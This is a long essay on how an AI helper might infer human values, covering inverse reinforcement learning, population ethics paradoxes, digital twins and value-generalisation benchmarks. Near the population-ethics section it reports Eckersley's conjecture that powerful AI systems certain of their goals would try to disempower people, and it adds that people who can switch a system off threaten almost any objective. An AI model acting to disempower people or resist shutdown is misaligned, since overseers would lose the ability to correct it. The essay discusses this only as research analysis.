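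Mechanical ventilators forced people to decide how their existing views about death applied to a new situation. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to say which of them mattered. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that such a patient should count as dead. Most countries now accept some version of this, but some religious communities don't, and it would be hard to tell who is right from what people did before ventilators.

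Copying minds would make it unclear what a person's wish to survive refers to. Derek Parfit made such cases famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with a machine that scans a traveller and builds an exact replica on Mars. Suppose a woman has 30 years left to live, and a scan would shorten her life by 10 years but create a copy with all her memories and her character, who would live for another 50. If she wants this body to go on living, she should refuse, because the scan leaves her with 20 years instead of 30. If she wants somebody with her memories and character to go on living, she should accept, because she and the copy would live 70 years between them. She has always worn a seat belt, but that doesn't show which of the two she wants, because so far nobody has been able to save her memories without saving her body.

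Parfit thought that memory and character matter more than being the same person, and many readers find his arguments convincing. Others feel sure that the replica is somebody else. A helper that adopted Parfit's view would be taking a side in a philosophical dispute on her behalf.

Other concepts will still apply but will no longer favor the same outcomes. The things people enjoy now overlap a good deal with the things they are glad to have done. An evening with friends scores well on both measures and an evening in a traffic jam scores badly, so a helper that uses either measure will make mostly the same choices. Technology could make possible a drug that gives endless pleasure but leaves a person with nothing to be proud of, or a life of great achievements with no enjoyment. The essayist Scott Alexander made this point about moral theories in 2018. They all support giving to charity and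 not stealing from the poor, but following each one to the extreme would lead to a different and bizarre world. A more powerful helper makes this problem worse because it searches more options for the highest score, and the options that score highest on one measure tend to be those where the two measures differ most.

### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't evaluate some experiences in advance, even if they have all the facts. She asks the reader to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like until you do it too. Her more ordinary example is having a first child. In both cases, she argues, you lack the experience you need to judge how good the outcome would be for you, and the experience may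 also change what you care about.

People who have already become vampires can give you good evidence about how you would feel afterwards. If 95 per cent of them are delighted, and they were much like you beforehand, you will probably be delighted too. But you can't tell from their delight whether they discovered that vampire life suits what they had always wanted or acquired new wants that it suits. The man whose injection made him want nothing but tap water would also report that he was delighted.

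Paul suggests that we should sometimes choose or refuse such experiences according to whether we want to find out what we would become. That may be a reasonable way to decide about one's own life, but it doesn't help someone deciding for a person who is no longer there to want to find out. Distant outcomes could include new senses, thousand-year lives and new forms of companionship, so such experiences may be common in the far future even if they are rare now.

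### What the complete policy already contains

A strong objection to much of this is that we don't have to extrapolate from a person's old behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern an observer who sees a person under one set of transition dynamics. In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the observer has the person's complete policy, which includes what they would do after learning that the new technology exists. We can therefore look up what the farmer does when every calf is female.

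In her case, one more observation is enough to determine her rewards for a male calf, m, and a female calf, f. Her old behaviour implies that (m + f)/2 = 1. If breeding is worth −1 to her under the new conditions, then f = −1 and m = 3. If it is still worth 1, both rewards are 1.

Several results show that this works in general. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose the environments needs only a few to remove all ambiguity about the rewards except the harmless ambiguity about scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues show that two environments that differ enough are sufficient to recover the rewards up to a constant, assuming that rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on the action's outcome. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement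 Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for when observing several agents is enough. It also gives conditions under which the data will yield the right behaviour in a new environment even though the reward function remains uncertain.

So the theorems about transfer are much less of a problem for someone with the complete policy than for someone with 20 years of ordinary observations. They show that no amount of ordinary observation is enough, and any real helper would have little other evidence. But the reply does answer the farmer objection for the easy goal inference problem, which assumes the complete policy.

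It doesn't solve the problem of the man with the wine. Offering to buy the bottle from him just before he opens it may not separate the two accounts. If he enjoys owning it and dreads drinking it, we might expect him to be eager to sell. But suppose he loses 2 points whenever he parts with the bottle, whether he drinks it, sells it or breaks it. Drinking is still worth −1, since the wine gives him 1. If the buyer's money is also worth 1, selling is worth −1 too, so waiting in order to sell comes to 0.9, the same as for a man who gets nothing from owning the bottle. The two accounts also agree about longer waits if he loses 0.2 for each extra year he keeps the bottle.

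Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, so as long as the man's discount factor stays at 0.9, his behavior in a new situation couldn't show which of the two accounts is right. We would have to observe him with a different discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same rewards under two discount factors is enough, but nobody can adjust only a person's patience. The complete policy does include what he would do after learning that he will live to be 1,000. Learning this might well make him more patient, but it might also change how much he likes wine or how he feels about losing things, and we would need to rule that out.

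### Answers from people in unfamiliar conditions

These positive results also assume that we know how the person's behaviour relates to her rewards in each new environment. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, and Cao and colleagues assume that the agent follows their model, with known values for λ and γ. People are least likely to fit any such assumption just after their environment has changed radically.

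Suppose the farmer values every calf at 1. When the sorted semen arrives, she thinks it is a swindle and will make her cow ill, so she avoids it as firmly as if breeding with it were worth −1. An observer who assumes that she understands the product will conclude that f = −1 and m = 3, meaning that she strongly prefers male calves, when she has no preference between the sexes. This observation was supposed to settle her preferences, but the observer infers the wrong ones because its error model fits her old behaviour but not her response to the new product.

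Economists face a version of this problem. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of a new government policy from statistics collected under the old one. People decide differently when the rules change, so the old patterns may not hold. Cao and colleagues take this as a reason to learn people's actual rewards, which should stay the same when the rules change. That is sensible if only the rules and the resulting plans change. But a new technology may also bring new false beliefs and temptations, which would change both the planner and the transition dynamics.

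If a neighbour tries the semen and the cow stays healthy, the farmer will probably use it herself after a few springs, as she would have from the start if she had trusted it. Few people would deny that her first reaction was the mistake. It is also somewhat encouraging that many people who found organ transplants disturbing at first came to accept them.

The woman considering the scan has no such series of springs. Her complete policy contains many reactions to the scan. She accepts if told that the machine will carry on her life in a second body, but refuses if told that it will take 10 years of her life and give 50 to a duplicate. She accepts again after a month of reading Parfit, but not if she reads his critics last. After living beside her copy for 20 years, she finds the question silly and can't imagine having refused.

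Professional philosophers judged a railway accident differently depending on which story they read first, so her answers about copying would probably be no steadier. In her first conversations, she may be confused about what the machine does. After 20 years she is no longer confused, but the machine has changed her. Her copy, who exists only because of the scan, has an obvious interest in the answer. The helper can predict all these reactions perfectly, but to decide about the scan, it has to treat some of them as mistakes before she has lived with the result.

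## Population ethics: intuitions that no ranking can satisfy

If the woman accepts the scan, the world will contain one more person. Her copy would have 50 years to live, and if those years go well, that might be a reason to make the copy, apart from anything the woman herself gains. But it might not be a reason, since nobody loses anything if the copy never exists.

Plans for the distant future raise the same question about billions of people. Her fund could go towards lowering the risk of human extinction, settling other planets, or keeping the Earth's population small and comfortable. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) mentions the first two and adds climate change, which may reduce the number of people the planet can support. We can usually take the number of people as given in everyday choices, but a helper planning for a thousand years can't, because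 almost any large policy will change who is born and how many people there are. The helper needs a *population axiology*, a ranking of possible populations that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live.

### The total, average and critical-level views

Suppose we can measure how good a life is for the person living it, on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad, 100 is excellent, and anything below 0 is bad.

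On the *total view*, the better population is the one with the larger sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. On the *average view*, it is the one with the larger sum divided by the number of people. On a *critical-level view*, we subtract a chosen level from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. The total view is the special case in which the critical level is 0.

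Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with 16 people at welfare level 25. The figures below for the total and average views are theirs, and two critical levels have been added.

| View | Four people at 50 | 16 people at 25 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 400 | The larger |
| Average | 50 | 25 | The smaller |
| Critical level of 10 | 4 × 40 = 160 | 16 × 15 = 240 | The larger |
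| Critical level of 20 | 4 × 30 = 120 | 16 × 5 = 80 | The smaller |

All of these views have consequences that many philosophers find hard to accept. The average view implies that adding people at −90 improves a world where everyone is at −100. With a critical level of 20, adding 100 people at 10 makes the world worse by 1,000, while adding one person at −100 makes it worse by only 120. The critical-level view therefore implies that we should prefer to add the one person in torment, even though the other 100 would all have been glad to be alive. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

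### The mere addition paradox

Parfit introduced the problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Here is a version with small numbers.

| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same ten at 100, and ten more at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | Twenty people at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

The step from A to A+ adds ten people with good lives and takes nothing from anybody. Suppose the new people live on an island the first ten will never discover, so nobody treats them unfairly. The intuition is that merely adding good lives doesn't make a world worse.

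In the step from A+ to B, the first ten people lose 20 points each and the islanders gain 30 each. The number of people stays the same, and the total and average go up. Intuitively, a change that makes people equal and better off on the whole is an improvement.

The last intuition is that rankings are transitive. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. So a population of 20 people at 80 is better than one of ten people at 100, which may not sound so bad. *Was lockdown life worth living?* recounts that Parfit imagined the people in a population like B might have worse housing, more crowded schools and somewhat lower incomes, but would still live well.

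We can repeat the argument by adding 20 people at 40 to the 20 people at 80, then bringing everyone to 64. Each round doubles the number of people and multiplies their welfare by 0.8. After ten rounds, there are 10,240 people at about 10.7. After 20 rounds, there are more than ten million people at about 1.2, whose lives are barely worth living. By the same intuitions as before, this population is better than the ten people at 100.

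This is an instance of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, states it generally: for any population of equally excellent lives, there is a better population of lives with very low positive welfare. On the total view, every round is an improvement, so we have to accept the conclusion. On the average view, we reject the first addition because it lowers the average from 100 to 75. With a critical level of 20, we accept five additions and reject the sixth, because the newcomers' welfare would be about 16.

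### Four conditions that conflict

Someone who dislikes the result might reject mere addition, so the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has looked for contradictions among conditions that are harder to reject. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets out the simplest of Arrhenius's theorems, which has four conditions.

- *Quality*: there is some population of equally excellent lives that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
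- *Dominance addition*: if we make everyone who already exists better off, and also add people with good lives, the world doesn't become worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: suppose a few people are well off and many others are badly off. If there are enough of the badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to live at a chosen level in between, even one only a little above the lowest.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

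Suppose the woman accepts all four conditions and thinks that ten people at 100 are enough to satisfy the quality condition. We raise those ten people to 101 and add a million people at 1. Dominance addition implies that this is no worse than the original ten at 100. Suppose she also thinks that a million is enough for the inequality condition. Then it would be at least as good for all 1,000,010 people to be at 2. Egalitarian dominance implies that it would be better still for all of them to be at 3.

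So 1,000,010 people at 3 are better than ten people at 100. But a life at 3 is barely worth living, so by the quality condition the ten people are at least as good, and she has contradicted herself. If she thinks ten excellent lives are too few, or a million isn't enough, she can choose larger numbers and the argument will still work.

Dominance addition is easier to accept than mere addition because the people who already exist also gain. The conflict doesn't depend on measuring welfare precisely. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 only rank lives, and Arrhenius's theorems require only an ordering, which can be incomplete. He also points out that the conflict would remain even if we had all the information about people's welfare that we could wish for.

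### What people say about these choices

A helper needs to know what ordinary people think as well as what philosophers think. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people recruited online in the United States.

In one experiment, 369 people imagined adding one person to a world that was either empty or held ten billion people, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding a very happy person averaged 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Adding a very unhappy person averaged 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. These ratings count against the view that creating happy people is morally neutral. However, in the *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the result because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

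Participants cared about both average and total happiness. In a study of 789 people, participants on average preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 equally happy ones, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. In another study, of 825 people, most favoured 4,000 people at happiness level 60 over 6,000 at level 40, although total happiness was the same. Only 47 per cent recognised that the totals were equal, but those who did showed the same preference.

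In two further experiments, with 461 and 482 people, the smaller population had the higher average and the larger one had the higher total. The smaller population always consisted of 1,000 people at 100. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, 1 means that the smaller population is clearly better, 4 that the two are equally good, and 7 that the larger one is clearly better.

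| Larger population | Gut reaction | After thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| A billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |

A billion people at welfare level 50 have 500,000 times the total welfare of 1,000 people at level 100, yet participants leaned towards the 1,000 even after thinking about it. They would probably have liked a billion people at level 1 even less, though nobody asked them about that.

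Adding 1,000 people at 50 is the first step of the mere addition paradox on a larger scale. The researchers explained that the two groups would live too far apart ever to meet. People who answered intuitively tended to think that the addition made things worse, while those who thought harder were about evenly balanced. Many people therefore seem to reject mere addition, or to hold it only weakly. None of these experiments tested dominance addition, in which the first 1,000 people would also have gained.

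The same participants also tended to say that, in general, it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than the current average. But 27 per cent supported creating such people in general and opposed it in the specific cases. Even more participants, 35 per cent, contradicted themselves about miserable populations. Participants tended to think that adding 1,000 people at −90 improved a world of 1,000 people at −100, and thinking harder didn't reverse this. Yet they also said that it was bad, in general, for people with lives not worth living to come into existence, even when those people were less miserable than average.

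Many participants probably found the task confusing. In the experiment with 461 people, the researchers had excluded 159 others who couldn't say what a welfare level of 0 meant, though including them gave the same pattern. "After thought" means only that people had read an instruction to reflect during a short online survey. The shift towards totals was small, and longer reflection might increase or undo it.

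### What a helper can infer from the conflict

If the woman sincerely holds all four of Arrhenius's conditions, no reward function that gives each population a single number can fit everything she says. A helper with her complete policy and unlimited computation could find the contradiction at once and, for each condition she might give up, work out which rankings satisfy the other three.

| Condition given up | A ranking that satisfies the other three | Ten people at 100, or 1,000,010 at 3? |
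|---|---|---|
| Quality | The total view | The larger population |
| Dominance addition | The average view | The ten |
| Inequality aversion | Judge a population by its best-off member | The ten |
| Egalitarian dominance | Treat all populations as equally good | Either |

She would probably reject the last two rankings as soon as she saw them. That leaves, among others, the total and average views, which favour opposite futures. The helper can calculate what each would lead to, but it can't learn from the calculation which of her convictions to override.

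Eckersley points out that training a system on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. People who compare outcomes two at a time will express all the conflicting intuitions in their choices. A system that must turn those choices into a single ranking will violate some of them, and which ones may depend on the comparisons its trainers happened to ask for.

The theorem doesn't show that everyone's preferences conflict in this way. The woman may never have accepted one of the conditions, or she may accept it only until she sees what it implies. If she always gives up dominance addition, no matter how someone explains the contradiction to her, the helper has a good reason to discard that condition. If she gives up a different condition each time, the helper has much less evidence about which one to discard. Caviola and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real possibility, since many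 of their participants endorsed a principle in general but rejected it in particular cases.

It may also not matter which view she holds. Greaves and Ord note that living standards have risen over the centuries, so more generations at the present standard would raise the average across all of history. A believer in the average view might then want humanity to survive, as a believer in the total view does. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether all the rival views might support the same climate policy. A helper should check for such agreement first. The views are less likely to agree when the choice is between a small, flourishing population and a vast one whose members are only just glad to be alive.

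### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers think we should give up the quality condition. A life barely worth living is still worth living, and we may recoil from the vast population because we can't really imagine how many people it contains. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people offered about as much money to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. If our feelings hardly change when the number grows a hundredfold, we have some reason to distrust them about a population of billions.

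Commenting on elliottthornley's (2021) forum post *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, the economist Dean Spears urged philosophers to stop requiring a satisfactory theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and elliottthornley agreed that a theory could imply it and still be satisfactory.

But Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is aimed at this position. Someone who accepts that a vast population of barely good lives is better than a small, excellent one may still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that such a population can be better even if it also includes any number of people in terrible suffering. The total view implies this too. Ten lives at −100 and 2,001 lives at 1 total 1,001 points, while ten lives at 100 total 1,000.

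The 2011 theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and combines it with four other conditions.

- *Weak quality addition*: it is at least as good to add some number of excellent lives as to add some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.
- *General non-extreme priority*: if enough people go from barely good lives to excellent ones, this makes up for a slight loss to one person.
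- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding good lives instead, however many, is at least as good.
- *Non-elitism*: one person can lose slightly if this brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.

Each population in the next table is at least as good as the one above it. As before, lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | Condition that supports the step |
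|---|---|
| A vast number of people at 3 | |
| Some excellent lives and a limited number of people at 3 | Weak quality addition, with general non-extreme priority |
| More excellent lives and some terrible ones | General non-extreme priority, applied many times |
| The same excellent lives and a vast number of people at 1 | Weak non-sadism |
| Everyone at 1 or 2 | Non-elitism, applied many times |

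Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that the first and last populations are the same size. Egalitarian dominance then implies that the first is better than the last, which makes the ranking circular.

One way to avoid this theorem's conclusion is to reject general non-extreme priority. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering does so because it denies that making happy people happier can compensate for somebody else's suffering. The circular ranking then no longer follows, so the essay calls Arrhenius's theorems "non-issues" for such a view. Taken strictly, though, the view would rule out a great improvement in a billion happy lives if it pushed one person's welfare slightly below 0. Caviola and colleagues' participants were less strict when 278 of them considered happiness and suffering of equal intensity. Those who judged a whole population thought, on average, that it was good overall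 if at least 62 per cent of its members were happy.

Other philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have questioned transitivity. Without it, we could keep every comparison in the table and accept the circle. But Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to choose, without using transitivity. The conditions then forbid every available option, so a helper choosing among five possible futures would have no permissible choice, even though some future will happen whatever it does.

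### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley argued from these theorems that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function (here, a reward function) that puts all outcomes in a single order. He had in mind systems that allocate doctors' time, assess defendants in criminal courts or control weapons, as well as more general AI acting without its designers' input. He thought it irresponsible to build in the Repugnant Conclusion or any of its rivals while people disagree so much about them. He wanted such systems to be explicitly uncertain instead.

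One way to do this is to leave some comparisons open, as the helper did with the clinics and the sea wall. Arrhenius's framework already allows gaps in the ranking, so leaving gaps doesn't let us satisfy all his conditions as he states them. We still have to weaken some of the conditions, and Eckersley proves that we need to leave at least two steps of the circle open. If we settled all but one, transitivity would settle the last one too.

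In the four-condition example, the woman could keep believing that 1,000,010 people are better off at 3 than at 2, and that having everyone at 2 is at least as good as having ten people at 101 and a million at 1. She would leave open how the original ten people at 100 compare with any of these populations. This position is consistent, and probably close to what many people feel. But the helper would still have no answer to the question it most needs to settle, which is whether to aim for a few excellent lives or a great many poor ones.

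Another version leaves open whether a new life improves the world if its welfare falls within some range. A related intuition is that creating people whose welfare falls within such a range is neutral. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret this intuition without implying moral reasons in favour of an empty future, which few of its supporters want.

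Eckersley suggests that a system that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Asking a person is often sensible in a hospital, but it is less useful to a helper that acts after the woman has died. Doing nothing also results in one population rather than another.

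His second proposal is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that one population is better than another. He proves that this also has limits. Any complete and consistent ranking breaks at least one step of the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each step must add up to at least 1. With four steps, at least one has a 25 per cent or greater probability of being broken, so the system can't be nearly sure of respecting all four conditions.

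The system then needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. If it gives each of the four steps a 75 per cent chance of being right, and always follows the more likely answer when it compares two populations, its preferences will form a circle, just as the woman's did.

Greaves and Ord examine a different rule, which weights each view's valuation by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the helper gives the average view 99 per cent and the total view 1 per cent, and compares 1,000 people at welfare level 100 with a larger population of N people at level 1. The average view contributes 0.99 × 99, or about 98 points, in favour of the smaller population. The total view contributes 0.01 × (N − 100,000) points in favour of the larger one. Once N exceeds 109,801, the rule favours the larger population, although the helper is almost certain that it is worse.

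Points of average welfare and points of total welfare are hard to compare because they aren't the same unit, and Greaves and Ord discuss several ways of comparing units across theories. But even if each point of average welfare counts a thousand times as much, the rule still ranks the larger population higher once it has more than 9,901,000 people. They prove that for a wide range of views, the total view determines the ranking when populations are large enough, however little credence we give it. If we give some credence to critical-level views, one of those may determine the ranking instead. They accept that the rule therefore leads to something like the Repugnant Conclusion, and have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the rule.

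The weighted sum also gives every population a single number, so a helper that maximises it has a utility function. To avoid this, Eckersley would need one of the other rules he mentions, such as choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or asking for supervision when no option is clearly best. He grants that systems using such rules will sometimes violate the conditions, but claims they won't always violate the same one. That seems reasonable for a hospital making thousands of small decisions, but a choice about how many people will ever live might come only once.

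Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower everyone else, while systems that are uncertain of their goals will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either claim, and the exception in the second could be large, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly any objective it might have.

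## Whether AI models that predict human judgement solve the problem

If asked whether a billion lives barely worth living are better than a thousand excellent ones, a current language model will explain what people tend to think and why they disagree. In 2015 this ability was only a forecast, and Christiano expected that even good predictions would leave open what people want. He could imagine cognitive science eventually settling that question, but he thought it much more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined."

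An optimist might reply that language models learn from much more than a table of actions. People write about what they regret, warn their friends against bad decisions and argue over whether somebody made a mistake. A model that has learned to predict this writing may have acquired an error model without anyone designing one.

The hope that AI models of human judgement will solve the problem combines three claims: that a model can predict what a person will say or do, that it can identify which of her actions she would call mistakes, and that it can do both in situations nobody has ever considered. Most of the evidence so far concerns prediction.

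### Predicting choices in experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on the records of 160 psychological experiments, in which some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They trained it to predict each choice from a written account of the experiment up to that point. They set aside the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

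Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric mean) to the options these people chose, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

The team also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training data. In one, participants flew on magic carpets, while the training data had only a version with spaceships. Centaur assigned a probability of 60 per cent to people's actual choices, against 54 for the specialised model. For logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of the training, the probability was only about 19 per cent, up from 15 for plain Llama. So the training helped with unfamiliar material, though a new story differs much less from the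 training data than a new subject does.

It is less clear what Centaur has learned about the people. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur did worse than before, but it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding then deleted everything except the sequence of keys each person pressed. Even without any information about what the participants were trying to achieve, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Some of its accuracy must come from patterns in the key presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, which are not evidence of what anybody wanted.

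### Predicting particular people

A helper needs to predict one person's judgements, so studies of *digital twins* are more relevant. A digital twin is a language model that receives a lot of information about a person and is meant to answer new questions as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in surveys, played five games for money and repeated the tests two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given both the interview and the surveys, the model matched 72.8 per cent of a person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work. Given only a few demographic facts, it matched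 60.4 per cent, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answers to only 79.5 per cent of the questions. The AI twins are therefore fairly close to the best anyone could expect, but a twin that predicted a participant's answers as reliably as she repeats them would still disagree with her on about a fifth of the questions. For those questions, it is hard to say what a perfect prediction of her opinion would be.

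Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The twins did much worse on the games, which the interviews barely covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice in each game.

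A harder test uses questions that are new to everybody. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and Gui (2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions so that others could build digital twins of them. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the first twins matched people's answers about 88 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

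| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here means closeness, so predicting 6 when somebody answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation is higher when people who gave high answers also have twins that gave high answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins that predict 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that predict 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Giving the twins 500 answers helped them order people slightly better but barely brought their predictions closer to what each person said. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a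 model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

Park and colleagues found the opposite on the General Social Survey, where their best twins agreed more with the person than with a generic model. They used a newer model and asked about matters people had discussed at length. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the correlation above 0.232, so I suspect the questions explain much of the difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models often got a low average error by staying near the population average.

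This failure is a problem for the woman with the fund because how she values lives 500 years from now is a new question for her. A twin that falls back on the average would give the helper other people's view of the future as if it were hers.

### From predictions to mistakes

Even a perfect twin of the man at the station would buy the sandwich every Friday, because he does. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explicitly aims for twins that reproduce a person's characteristic gaps and the limits of their rationality. Market researchers need this, but it leaves the helper with an imitation of the man, as Christiano said accurate prediction would.

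Peng and colleagues found that current twins know more and reason better than the people they model. For example, many people stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment, which their training data probably described, but not in a new one.

Treating whatever the twin does differently as a correction of the person's mistakes might work when the mistakes are about facts. A twin of the driver that knows the bypass takes 18 minutes would take it, if time was all she cared about. But in Park and colleagues' games, the "rational" choice was the one that earned the most money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player divides a sum with somebody who has no say, so the rational choice is to keep everything. If we counted departures from that as mistakes, we would be correcting people's generosity. When the team trained a different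 model on other participants' choices, it erred towards contributing too much instead. These differences depend on the model's training, and they are a poor guide to what the players would regret.

A more promising approach is to describe the man's Fridays to a language model and ask whether he is making a mistake. Its answer draws on what people have written about mistakes, so we no longer have to infer an error model from his behaviour.

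### Barnett's argument

The best-known case that models can already answer such questions is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that building AI that does what people want is difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had written about someone who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A machine that grants the wish literally might throw her out of the building, but the person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things that nobody would think to list.

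Barnett distinguished between producing a function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person could and making an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He argued that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first was easier than expected. You can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer, or that MIRI had thought an advanced AI would fail to understand people.

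Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. Another commenter pointed out that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would think this had solved part of the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone would be slow and wouldn't know the background to a decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models care about our preferences in some sense, and that the difficulty is making powerful systems care robustly, including when they search much harder for ways to achieve their goals.

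Much of this argument is about who predicted what and whether an AI will act on what it knows. Even if Barnett is right about both, we can still ask how good the function has to be. His standard was "about as good as humans", and he thought it unreasonable to demand more in order to avoid a catastrophe. That seems right for the burning building, where almost everyone agrees about what the person wanted.

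But ordinary human judgement ranked the clinics, the sea wall and the 500-year trust in a circle. Even a thoughtful friend on the telephone, with all the background and unlimited time, might do no better. A function as good as human judgement would therefore help greatly with near outcomes but have the same trouble with distant ones. Kovarik's worry about harder searching also applies, because a powerful helper looks for the outcomes that score highest, which may be strange ones on which nobody has tested the function. Another commenter said it remains an important question how well a model's knowledge of our values generalises to unfamiliar contexts.

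### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests one kind of generalisation. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain the treatment options at length, even when this means a longer wait. All these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors. These conclusions lead to different predictions when the patient has to choose between a specialist who explains things and a family doctor who doesn't.

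The benchmark creates this situation on purpose. Each user chooses between AI assistants that differ in a value, such as avoiding harm or correcting past errors, and in a superficial feature, such as formal or informal language. A model is given 5, 20 or 40 example choices in which the assistant with the preferred value always has the same superficial feature. It then has to predict a choice in which the other assistant has that feature.

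Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value in 30 per cent of cases on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All nine did worse than chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because they kept focusing on the superficial features. Telling them to generalise from the value raised the average only to 33 per cent. The newest of the nine dates from April 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

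### Why the examples cannot settle it

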